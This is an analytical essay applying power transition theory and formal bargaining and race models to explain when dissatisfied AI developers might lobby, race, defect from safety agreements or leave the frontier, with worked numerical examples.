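# What dissatisfaction with the status quo would mean for AI developers

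## The status quo AI developers face, and what it means to reject it

Power transition theory tries to explain when great powers go to war. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that war is most likely when a challenger comes close to matching the strongest state, and then only if the challenger is unhappy with the existing order. This was nearly the reverse of the older view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. Organski expected the aggressor to come from a "small group of dissatisfied strong countries", and Greve and Levy still describe the theory as requiring a challenger to be rising, dissatisfied and near parity before the risk of a major war peaks.

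Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid. The state at the top built the order to suit itself and defends it, partly by force and partly through international organisations in which it and its allies hold extra votes. Other states get little, and many of them think the system is rigged. The dominant state can ignore them while they are weak, but trouble starts when one of them becomes strong enough to challenge the order.

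Strength alone does not make a rising power an aggressor, though popular versions of the theory tend to leave this out. In *Beyond Peace and War* (2015), the political scientist Carsten Rauch criticised writers who treat every rising power as a future aggressor. A government that makes this mistake and tries to contain a contented rising power may produce the dissatisfaction it feared.

Organski's theory applies only loosely to the companies that build advanced AI. A few US companies lead, others are trying to catch up, and several of those others think the arrangement is unfair. If Organski's logic holds for them, whether they keep safety agreements depends on how content they are as well as how strong they are. But companies do not fight wars, and they live under governments that can fine them or shut them down. No single developer set up the AI order the way Organski's dominant state set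 up the international one. The leading labs, the cloud companies that rent them chips, and the US government are all at the top.

### From grievance to challenge

The status quo among AI developers is the existing distribution of computing power, markets, rules and safety obligations. A grievance is a specific complaint about it, for example that a company cannot buy the chips it wants or that a licence costs small firms too much. A developer with a grievance is dissatisfied only if it judges that challenging the status quo would leave it better off, after costs, than accepting it. It becomes revisionist only once it acts to change or break the status quo, which it can do lawfully by campaigning in earnest for different rules.

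A developer can have a real grievance and still be satisfied with the status quo. A lab may resent a reporting rule for years but obey it throughout, because breaking it would lose the lab a government contract worth far more than the paperwork costs.

Scholars of power transitions have often blurred this. Rauch's complaint is that they use satisfaction to measure two things at once: what a state dislikes about the order, and how hard it is prepared to push for something else. Rauch gives the second a variable of its own, "will to power", which covers how active a state is abroad, whether it has an order of its own to propose, and what means it is ready to use. (Dissatisfaction in Rauch's sense is a matter of dislike, so it sits closer to a grievance than to the net judgement defined above.)

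An unhappy state can be in one of four positions, depending on whether it has growing power and the will to use it. If it has neither, Rauch calls this "mute dissatisfaction". If it has the will without the power, it offers "powerless criticism". A state with the power but not the will "misses" its transition, and only a state with both is heading toward war. The nineteenth-century United States kept out of European affairs long after it had become the strongest country on paper. Rauch counts that as a transition missed or declined, and warns that such restraint may be temporary. Among AI developers, powerless criticism is probably the most common position, as when a small lab objects to everything about the present order but has no means of disrupting it.

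It also matters what the complaint is about. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, objected to placing states on a single line from content to rebellious. A "positionalist" state accepts the rules but wants more power under them, while a "reformist" state accepts its share of power but wants different rules. A "revolutionary" state wants both changed, and a status-quo state wants neither changed. These labels fit AI developers fairly well if compute and customers take the place of military strength. For example, a start-up that would be happy with the present regime if it had more chips is a positionalist.

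Two of their observations also apply to AI developers. First, a positionalist can turn revolutionary when it discovers that the rules keep it from gaining a larger share. A Chinese lab under US export controls is in roughly that situation. Second, the dominant actor may be the one that wants to rewrite the rules. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the best-placed labs in the world, were both campaigning for new systems of safety testing. That makes them reformists in Cooley and colleagues' classification, and we would overlook them if we looked for revisionists only among the laggards.

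### Compute, rules, markets and safety agreements

Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is the most lopsided part of the status quo. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners, and that their share had been shrinking.

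Owning chips is different from being able to use them, and even a leading developer can have a grievance about compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) puts five American developers at the head of the field: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, some of which, including Google, build competing models. Google DeepMind cannot use all the compute its parent owns, because Google rents much of it to other firms.

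For a company outside the established group, the obstacle to reaching the frontier is the cost of compute and infrastructure. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on them in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Chinese developers face both the bill and a legal barrier. Until late 2026 they could partly get around the barrier by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, mainly Malaysia, for as much as a quarter of their computing power. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in November that Washington had closed that route. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put US compute capacity that month at about seven times China's. The situation may still change. Rhodium Group's *Recursive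 Self-Denial*, from early December, describes US policy as poised between bargaining with China over chip controls and enforcing them strictly. A developer that expects the controls to ease has a reason to wait, whatever it thinks of the current terms.

The rules were also changing. Li (2026) reported in *AI's new gatekeepers* that by the middle of 2026 the US and Chinese governments both wanted a say in when companies release frontier models, who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted. Such rules most affect frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Those labs also have the most influence over the rules' content. That July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking with the White House about tools for slowing AI development. European developers had less influence. In *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*,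 Li (2026) described a June summit in France where the leading companies called for global rules while American strategic interests increasingly shaped them.

New entrants suspect instead that safety rules protect the leading companies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that the big US labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models took some of their business. (Anyone can run and modify an open-weight model because its trained parameters are public.) The timing is convenient for the labs, but that does not make their warnings false. A rule can both reduce a real risk and protect incumbents.

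In markets, the leading US labs were again ahead, though less securely. Wang notes in Freedom Frequency that they can earn far more revenue than Chinese labs and use it to hire the best engineers, many of them Chinese. But in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance with open weights, which gave customers an alternative to buying from a closed lab. By late November the pressure was back on Chinese labs. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model).

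Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain whichever American lab won, since each had invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The prospects of European developers and new entrants depend much more on how the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures, based on whether models become interchangeable and whether entering the market continues to require enormous capital. Latecomers can catch up or settle into a niche if the capital barrier falls, but otherwise AI remains a business for giant companies. Newcomers could therefore become more or less dissatisfied even if no rules change.

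A safety agreement is any shared commitment to limit risk, such as a voluntary pledge, a binding treaty or a joint slowdown. In August 2026, the status quo included no formal agreement to pause or slow down, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), although OpenAI and Anthropic had each held models back. OpenAI called this "pacing," which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had asked the US government to create international tools for slowing down if AI began to escape human control.

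The leading labs are well placed because their employees are writing the drafts. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' letter. Chinese developers are probably the worst placed. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing and, in the same proposal, for tighter controls on the chips and distillation that Chinese labs rely on. Those labs would have some reason to treat the two requests as a single policy.

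### What an aggrieved developer can do

A dissatisfied AI developer has at least seven options. People who worry about safety usually focus on two of them, defection and racing harder.

- It can accept its place. Microsoft's chief executive has said in public that others may lead at the frontier, which is easier to say, as Siegler remarks, for a large investor in the leaders.
- It can lobby or sue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in favour of open-weight models, Axios reported.
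- It can stay out of agreements. Meta did this in 2025, when it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- It can defect, which means breaking a safety agreement it has joined. A lab that had promised to report dangerous incidents and then hid one would be defecting.
- It can race harder: spend more, move faster or take more risk in order to gain on rivals. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI.
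- It can find substitutes for what others deny it. Chinese labs with less compute have narrowed the gap by becoming more efficient, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models to the same end.
- It can leave the frontier. Amazon has perhaps gone part of the way. It says it is still working towards a frontier model, but Siegler sees less vigour in the effort than at other companies.

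Developers combine these ways of rejecting the status quo. A lab can lobby against chip controls, work around them and race its rivals in the same month. A developer cannot defect from an agreement it was never invited to join, so the most aggrieved developers may be bound by the fewest agreements.

Defection is different from racing harder, though people often lump them together. A lab can double its data-centre budget, hire away its rivals' engineers and release a model every month while keeping every promise it has made, as long as none concerned speed. A lab can also defect without speeding up, for example by quietly dropping a duty to report incidents because the reports embarrass it or help its competitors.

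Racing is itself a breach only when labs have agreed to go slowly. No formal slowdown was in force in August 2026, so a lab could race as hard as it liked then without breaking one. Because racing and breaking an agreement are otherwise separate, evidence that laggards take bigger risks is evidence about racing and doesn't show whether they would honour a reporting duty. A broken pledge also doesn't show whether the lab that broke it sped up.

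### Grievance or competitive position

The developers who complain most loudly are mostly the ones who are behind. Being behind gives a company reasons to race, cut corners, look for substitutes or quit, whether or not it feels wronged. The think tank Brookings attributes the compute shortage at Chinese labs to both US export controls and limited capital. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone. A Chinese start-up that could buy anything Nvidia sells would still be short of money, and would probably still try to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic's spending also suggests that a company can race without feeling wronged, since Anthropic is racing from a strong position.

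Restrictions make grievance hard to separate from competitive weakness, because they usually cause both at once, as the November rule on overseas chips did. The best test of whether grievance adds anything to what a developer's competitive position already predicts would be to compare two labs with equal compute, equally far behind, one short of compute because investors turned it down and the other because a government cut it off. If both behaved alike, grievance would add little to weakness as an explanation, and Organski's condition of dissatisfaction would not help explain how AI developers behave. If the lab that the government cut off were more willing to refuse a safety agreement, or to break one it would have benefited from keeping, grievance would matter in its own right. Real developers don't match this closely, so the evidence has to come from models, experiments and historical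 records as well as from the labs' own conduct.

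## When dissatisfaction leads to a challenge: theory from international relations

In his article *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), the political scientist Robert Powell defined dissatisfaction precisely enough to calculate with. He developed the approach further in his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999).

In Powell's model two states bargain over a territory. They take turns making offers, and either of them can stop talking and fight, in which case the winner takes everything. Let q be the share of the territory that one state holds now, p its chance of winning a war, and c what the war would cost it, on the same scale as the territory. Because the winner takes all, p is also the share the state can expect from fighting, on average. The state is dissatisfied if

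p − c > q

which means that it expects more from fighting, after costs, than from leaving things alone.

Suppose a developer has 10% of a market and thinks an open challenge, such as leaving a shared safety-testing scheme and releasing its models months earlier, would raise its share to 25%. It expects the resulting fines and lost customers to be equivalent to losing 5 points of market share. A challenge would therefore leave it with the equivalent of 20%, which is more than its current 10%, so the developer is dissatisfied. Its rivals could remove the motive for a challenge by letting its share rise to 20%. A regulator could also remove the motive by raising the expected losses to 15 points. The developer would then still have 10% of the market and the same complaints, but it would gain nothing from a challenge.

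### Why only one side can be dissatisfied

In Powell's model the two states can't both be dissatisfied at once. The second state holds 1 − q and wins with probability 1 − p, so it is dissatisfied if (1 − p) − c₂ > 1 − q. Adding this to the first state's condition, p − c₁ > q, gives

1 − c₁ − c₂ > 1

which is true only if c₁ + c₂ is below zero. Fighting would have to cost the two of them less than nothing.

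The developer's rivals together hold 90% of the market and would expect to keep 75% after a fight. If the fight did them 5 points' worth of damage too, they would end up with the equivalent of 70%. Any settlement that gave the developer between 20% and 30% of the market would therefore be better for both sides than a fight.

The proof assumes that both sides agree about p. If two labs each have half the market, and each is convinced that it would take 60% in a fight and lose 5 points in the process, both are dissatisfied and at least one is wrong. The proof also assumes that the prize is fixed, which is a strange assumption for AI.

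If both states know everything relevant, Powell's model never ends in war. The satisfied state offers the dissatisfied one just enough that it has no reason to fight, because the satisfied state would lose more in a war. So dissatisfaction normally leads to a better offer, and we need some further reason to expect a challenge.

Powell's explanation in 1996 was that neither state knows the other's costs. A generous offer is likely to keep the peace, but it gives up territory needlessly if a smaller one would have worked. The satisfied state therefore often offers less and accepts some risk of war. Powell analyzed a case in which each state thinks the other's cost could be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory. If g is the gap between p and q, the chance of war is g − g² until the gap reaches one half, and it stays at a quarter for larger gaps. For a gap of 15 points, like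 our developer's, the chance is about 13%. The figure itself means little because it depends on the range of costs Powell chose. But the finding that war is least likely when each side's share matches its strength holds much more generally.

This is a different warning sign from Organski's. He looked for a challenger close to parity with the leader, whereas on Powell's account an equal with an equal share is no threat, and neither is a weak state with a small one. The state to watch has much less than it could win. The Chinese developer of Kimi K3 arguably fitted that description in July 2026, with a frontier model but limited access to chips. (Whether a good model would have let it win more in an open challenge is another matter.)

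Some theorists doubt that dissatisfaction matters even this much. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found it unrelated to the likelihood of war in a model where domestic politics fixes what each state demands. Powell replied that the two are related once states choose their demands with the risk of war in mind. Which view applies to AI developers depends on how they set their demands. If a lab demands whatever its founder has promised investors, its demands may have little to do with its bargaining position, and Powell's condition will be a poor guide to its behaviour.

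Woosang Kim and James Morrow raised a different objection in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). They argued that grievances shouldn't accumulate, because a rising state can press its demands as it grows and the others have reason to grant them. They did find that a rising state is more willing to fight when it is more dissatisfied, is more tolerant of risk, or expects war to do it less harm. But their argument about grievances depends on the dominant side continuing to adjust. Washington did the reverse with its November 2026 rule on overseas chips, four months after Kimi K3.

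### What each grievance changes

The four grievances affect different terms of the condition. The figures below are invented and start from the developer with 10% of the market. The last column is p − c − q, so a positive number means the developer is dissatisfied.

| Situation | Present share (q) | Expected share (p) | Cost (c) | Net gain from a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 25 | 5 | +10 |
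| Chip controls that mostly weaken a challenge | 8 | 12 | 5 | −1 |
| Chip controls that mostly hurt present sales | 4 | 22 | 5 | +13 |
| Strict regulation with heavy fines | 8 | 25 | 18 | −1 |
| A licence that only incumbents can afford | 2 | 20 | 5 | +13 |
| Loss of a large market | 5 | 22 | 3 | +14 |

Denying a developer chips lowers q, because the developer can serve fewer customers, and lowers p, because it has less compute for mounting a challenge. Whether a challenge becomes more likely depends on which falls further and on the kind of challenge. Racing takes a lot of compute, but publishing the weights of a finished model takes very little and refusing to join a safety agreement takes none. Chip controls could therefore leave a developer less able to race but more inclined to stay out of safety agreements.

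Restrictive regulation lowers q for the developers it hits hardest, though a rule that burdens everyone equally may leave their shares unchanged. Stronger enforcement raises c. If the fines are heavy, a strict rule can cause a lot of grievance without giving developers a motive to break it, but if enforcement is weak, they have that motive too.

Licensing that favours incumbents pushes a new entrant's q towards zero. Its effect on c depends on who holds a licence. An incumbent that breaks the rules may lose its right to sell models, a penalty that can't apply to an entrant that never got a licence. Licensing may hardly change p if the entrant's challenge is a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign, but it also lowers p if the entrant needs to sell models in the same country.

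Losing market access lowers q. It probably also lowers c, because a country that has already banned a developer's products can't threaten to ban them again. Governments that use market access to enforce safety rules should worry about this, because a ban removes the threat that was making the developer comply. Over time, p may also fall as lost revenue limits what the developer can build.

### Why a good offer may not hold

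Even when each side knows how much the other would lose by fighting, they may fail to settle because neither can trust the other to keep the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that this commitment problem explains some wars better than ignorance does. By 1939 Britain was becoming surer of what Hitler wanted, and it fought because it was unwilling to let him have it.

A shift in power is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a latecomer has a 25% chance of beating the leader today and will have a 50% chance next year, and that any fight destroys a tenth of the market. If the leader fights now, it can expect three quarters of what survives, or 67.5% of the original market. If it waits, the latecomer will be able to demand at least 45% next year, because that is what it could then expect from a fight, and the leader will keep at most 55%. Both would do better than in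 a fight today if the latecomer permanently accepted 30%. But the leader knows that the latecomer will have reason to demand more next year, so it attacks now, even though it had no objection to the status quo.

In the general form of this model, with patient players, the side that is losing ground fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the coming rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If d is 10%, a rise of about 11 points is the threshold. Cheap fights and fast shifts are the dangerous combination. AI capabilities can shift quickly, so a leading lab might try to shut out a rising rival that had no plans to challenge anyone.

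Powell treats the advantage of striking first in the same way. If two equal labs would each win 60% by moving first but lose 5 points to the fighting, both prefer attacking, which leaves them 55%, to keeping half. Each might promise to wait, but a lab that waits gives the other the advantage. This is another way for both sides to be dissatisfied at once, and it doesn't require either to be mistaken.

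The leader's promises are no more reliable than the latecomer's. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) models a dominant state that controls resources a weaker state needs in order to grow. The weaker state invests too little because it expects the dominant state to take part of the proceeds. If the lost growth is worth more than the costs of war, the two states may find no bargain that both prefer to fighting, even when the weaker state's power is rising. The danger is greatest when the weaker state has few resources of its own and no institution restrains the dominant one.

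Their main case is Japan. Its economy grew from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940, but it bought much of its oil from the United States. Washington cut off the oil in July 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Monteiro and Debs don't claim that economics alone caused the war, and other scholars blame Japanese overconfidence. The case shows how their mechanism could work but doesn't test it.

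Monteiro and Debs say that their framework also applies to actors smaller than states, provided one can restrict the resources another needs to grow. Restricting a lab's access to chips fits this condition well. But the parallel is imperfect, because Japan could hope to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, while a lab that breaks a safety agreement gets no chips by doing so unless it can trade its return to the agreement for them. Being denied chips gives a lab a much better reason to look for substitutes, such as a domestic chip supply or more efficient training, than to break the agreement.

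Chips are also awkward to bargain over. James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) studies disputes over things that can make their owner stronger in the next dispute, such as territory. In Fearon's model, as Powell describes it, one side concedes a little at a time and the two sides never fight, so long as small concessions shift power only slightly. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession makes a large difference, as giving up a mountain pass might. By analogy, the leading labs could perhaps let a latecomer have more compute in small steps, but would balk at a shipment that let it train a frontier model.

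Any deal that offered a latecomer compute in return for joining a slowdown would have these problems. If the latecomer received the chips up front, it could then leave the slowdown. If the chips came later, the leaders could use the slowdown to secure their position and then withhold them. Staged deliveries and outside inspection would help, because neither side would have to trust the other with much at once.

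### From states to companies

Recent work on AI and power transitions is about countries. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), an August preprint, makes a conceptual argument that the theory suits AI because it already treats a country's power as the product of its population, economy and political capacity. AI affects all three, so it could change how fast the United States and China rise or decline. Cai (2025), in *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, is more hopeful about the same two countries and describes a "symbiotic competition" in which rivals continue to depend on each other. Neither account applies directly to companies, which differ from states in several ways that matter to Powell's condition.

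Unlike states, companies have governments above them. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell traces commitment problems to the lack of an authority strong enough to enforce a deal. Two American labs can sign a contract for compute and sue if one of them breaks it. An American lab and a Chinese lab have no shared court in which to sue, so the theory of war fits them better. Even at home, governments have less control over AI than they had over earlier strategic technologies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A government that is willing to punish a lab can still do so without funding it.

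Companies can also address commitment problems by merging, an option countries rarely find attractive. In what economists call the hold-up problem, a firm won't make a worthwhile investment if a partner can later take most of the return. Powell shows that this problem is closely related to his problem of shifting power. One common solution is to put both firms under a single owner. For example, a start-up that worries about its cloud supplier can sell itself to the supplier.

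Powell's states choose between the status quo and war, but a developer can also leave by selling up, moving into a quieter line of business, or letting its engineers go elsewhere. It will challenge only if p − c exceeds both q and the value of leaving. Our developer, which expected 20 points from a challenge, would do better to sell if a buyer offered the equivalent of 22. An easy exit should therefore reduce the number of challengers, although an outsider might mistake their departure for satisfaction with the status quo.

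Two actors can't both be dissatisfied, because one side's gain is the other's loss, but three can. If three labs each hold a third of the market, each might correctly expect 45% from a surprise challenge to the other two. Even after losing 5 points to the challenge itself, each would expect 40%, more than its current share, so all three are dissatisfied. Third parties can also tip a contest by changing sides. Powell cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, in which changes in foreign support often coincided with the end of the fighting. A cloud company or a large investor could similarly tip a contest between labs by switching its backing from one to another.

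The calculation changes again if the challenge itself enlarges the market, say because a price war brings in millions of new customers. The total cost of fighting can then be negative. If the market grows to 130, our developer's 25% is worth 32.5 and its rivals' 75% is worth 97.5. Before costs, both sides have gained on their original 10 and 90, so neither has much reason to prevent the fight, whatever its effect on safety.

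A company's leaders can also have different interests from the company. Powell describes a version of the model in which a faction in office starts a war that is bad for its country, because victory would improve its chances of staying in office. Similarly, a chief executive who expects the board to dismiss anyone who falls behind might break a safety agreement even if the company would be better off keeping it.

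Finally, AI developers share the harm of a disaster. Suppose the open challenge adds a 2% chance of an accident that wipes out the whole market. The developer, expecting 25% of that market, loses half a point on average, and its rivals lose a point and a half. People outside the industry might lose far more, but c doesn't include their losses. A gain of 10 points outweighs half a point, so the shared danger does little to deter this developer. It would do more to deter a leader with 90% at stake. The calculation changes if the people running the lab think the accident could kill them, or if the law makes the developer pay for the harm to everyone else.

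## Models of AI races: whether a developer that is behind speeds up, takes risks or gives up

A developer that is behind in a race can spend more, skip safety work to save time, or drop out. Theorists who model technology races disagree about which it will do, largely because they make different assumptions about what racing costs.

### A laggard's enmity and a leader's safety

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. So a team that sets its safety at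 0.8 lowers its score by 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster if it wins.

The remaining parameter is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Enmity is the closest thing in the model to a grievance. A developer that expects a victorious rival to shut it out has good reason to place little value on that victory, even if it bears the rival no ill will. But enmity concerns who wins in the future rather than how things are now, so a developer can be happy with its present position and still dread losing. Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same enmity, so they don't study one aggrieved developer among several contented ones.

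Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.6. To overtake, the laggard must set its safety 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is 0.5, the laggard has to go down to 0.2, and its AI would then work one time in five. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works half the time and the laggard values that success at 0.4, which also comes to 0.2 on average. The laggard has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, though, overtaking would pay. The leader's safety therefore settles at

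lead / e

or at 1 if the lead is bigger than e. With enmity of 0.3 the leader in this example could be completely safe, but with enmity of 1 it would run a 70% risk of disaster. A resentful laggard can make the race far more dangerous without winning it, because the leader takes the extra risk to stay in front.

Enmity has a large effect in other versions of the model too. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the overall risk when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. With two teams, a maximum of 1 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and about 42%. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams choose less safety.

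### When a laggard would break a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (May 2026) asked in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two rival states would each do better to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. In their model, each state either pauses or races. The same arithmetic also works for two labs.

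If both players make the same choice, the laggard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(lead / uncertainty))

where exp is the exponential function. Uncertainty here means how unclear it is what building superintelligence would take. When it is low, even a small lead is nearly decisive. With a lead of 1 and uncertainty of 1, the laggard wins 26.9% of the time.

Racing improves those odds but adds danger. A player that pauses has safety of 1. One that races has safety of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a player's odds (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) by

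exp((1 − safety) / uncertainty)

which is about 1.16 in this example. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 26.9% to 29.9%.

The last two terms are the winner's advantage, W, and the cost of catastrophe, C. A player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, so at W = 1 the loser is left with nothing. A catastrophe costs both players C. If s is a player's own safety and t is its rival's, its expected payoff is

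(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

If both developers pause, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.269 + 0.731(1 − W). If it races while the leader pauses, its expected payoff is 0.299(0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.701(1 − W). Racing is better for it only if W is above 1.47(1 + C). W can't be more than 1, so the laggard always prefers the moratorium. Racing would raise its chance of winning by three percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by four and a half. It would break the moratorium only if it preferred a catastrophe to a rival's safe victory, an attitude that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

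The answer is very different if cutting corners adds more speed. If the lead and the uncertainty are both 0.1, the developer that is behind starts with the same chance of winning as before, but racing now multiplies its odds by about four and a half.

| | Lead 1, uncertainty 1 | Lead 0.1, uncertainty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's chance of winning if both pause | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Its chance if it alone races | 29.9% | 62.2% |
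| Chance that it wins and causes a catastrophe | 4.5% | 9.3% |
| W above which it races | 1.47(1 + C) | 0.26(1 + C) |

If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), the laggard in the right-hand column breaks the moratorium once W passes 0.53. If C is above about 2.8, it keeps to the moratorium however large W is. The leader has less to gain from racing, and would keep to the moratorium once C passed about 0.4, even when the winner takes everything. Across a wide range of views about how bad a catastrophe would be, the leader would therefore keep to the moratorium and the laggard would not. If the leader is racing, the laggard pauses only at a much higher C, above about 13 when W is 1.

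Roussel and colleagues include hostility in W, but they don't model exclusion from compute or markets. Exclusion could be interpreted as a larger W, because a developer that expects to be refused chips, licences or customers after a rival's victory would keep less if it lost. A guaranteed share of the benefits would work like a smaller W. In the right-hand column with C = 1, a laggard that expected to keep 60% of the value of a safe win after losing (W = 0.4) would observe the moratorium, and one that expected to keep 20% (W = 0.8) would break it. In the left-hand column, neither would break the moratorium, because racing gains so little there that no amount of exclusion could make it worthwhile.

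This is an interpretation of the model, not one of its results, and any promise of a share in return for pausing would face Powell's commitment problem. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analysed a similar exchange, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. They found that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

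Oddly, the laggard in the moratorium model becomes more willing to race as the lead grows. With uncertainty of 0.1, the value of W at which it switches to racing falls from 0.39(1 + C) when the two are level to 0.19(1 + C) when the laggard's position is hopeless. This happens because the only downside to racing in the model is the danger, and a laggard that almost never wins will almost never cause a catastrophe. Real AI developers also have to spend heavily to race.

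### Why a laggard might give up

Economists who study patent races focus on the cost of staying in, and many expect the laggard to quit. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) modelled two firms trying to make the same discovery. Research costs money for as long as it continues, and a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with experience. They assumed that the race would be profitable for one firm alone but not for two that both stayed to the end. Under those conditions, any head start, however small, makes the follower drop out immediately.

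To see why, suppose the discovery is worth 100 and each firm would have to spend 60 to stay to the end (the numbers are invented). The leader has a 55% chance of winning and the follower 45%, so at the start both expect to lose money. Once each has spent 10, however, only 50 remains to be spent. The leader's expected winnings of 55 are more than that, so it will certainly stay, while the follower's are only 45, so it should leave. The follower can foresee this, so it never competes, despite having had nearly an even chance of winning.

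This is an extreme version of what economists call the discouragement effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models when rival labs stop, traces the idea through the 1983 paper and two papers by Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987).

The follower behaves differently if it can overtake the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. In one of their examples, research has two stages, and a follower that is lucky in the first can jump ahead and force the former leader out. In another, firms learn about each other's efforts only after a delay, so the follower can catch up before the leader responds. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, but a firm that falls far enough behind still gives up. A follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, and a fair chance of winning from behind isn't enough.

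AI developers can leapfrog a rival by finding a more efficient training method, keeping their progress secret, or learning from the rival's published model. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, a 2026 paper on contest theory, says that whether a leader's extra effort in a research race makes the laggard's effort more or less productive depends on patent protection, how easily others can reverse-engineer the product, and how much knowledge leaks out. If that carries over to AI, open weights and distillation encourage laggards to stay in the race, and a successful crackdown on distillation would discourage them.

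The assumption that only one firm can make money also matters. If the market can support several firms, one that is behind can stay in and profit without ever expecting to lead. That may describe AI better than a patent race does, at least for companies with large customers of their own. Experiments also suggest that people are harder to discourage than the theory implies. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), players bid less only when their rival's head start was fairly large, and even then the drop was smaller than the theory predicted.

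### Laggards who can still win

Unlike a patent racer, an AI developer that is behind can deploy a dangerous technology before understanding it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice for two states competing to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the version it has or wait and learn more. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing (e is again called enmity) and −1 for a disaster.

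In this model, a laggard whose technology has little chance of working is fairly safe. It leaves the technology unused, since deploying it would mean accepting the danger for almost no gain. A laggard with low enmity also waits, because losing isn't so bad. The dangerous laggard is desperate to win and has technology that might succeed. Whether a laggard gambles depends roughly on its enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its technology, so the greater the enmity, the less effective the technology has to be.

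A laggard like this becomes more careful if it catches up. In one numerical example, a state that deploys the best version it can build runs an 11% risk of disaster on each attempt. After learning more, it could get the same performance at a risk of 1%. The laggard accepts the 11% risk because it is too far behind to wait. The leader may respond by taking more risks too, partly to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

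This makes pushing a laggard back a risky policy. Restrictions may make it stop trying if they leave it with no real chance, but if they turn a near-equal into a frustrated competitor that could still win, they may cause the recklessness they were meant to prevent. The Chinese developer of Kimi K3 was much closer to being a frustrated near-equal than to having no real chance. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity, or giving both sides reasons not to deploy, may work better than having third countries help laggards catch up.

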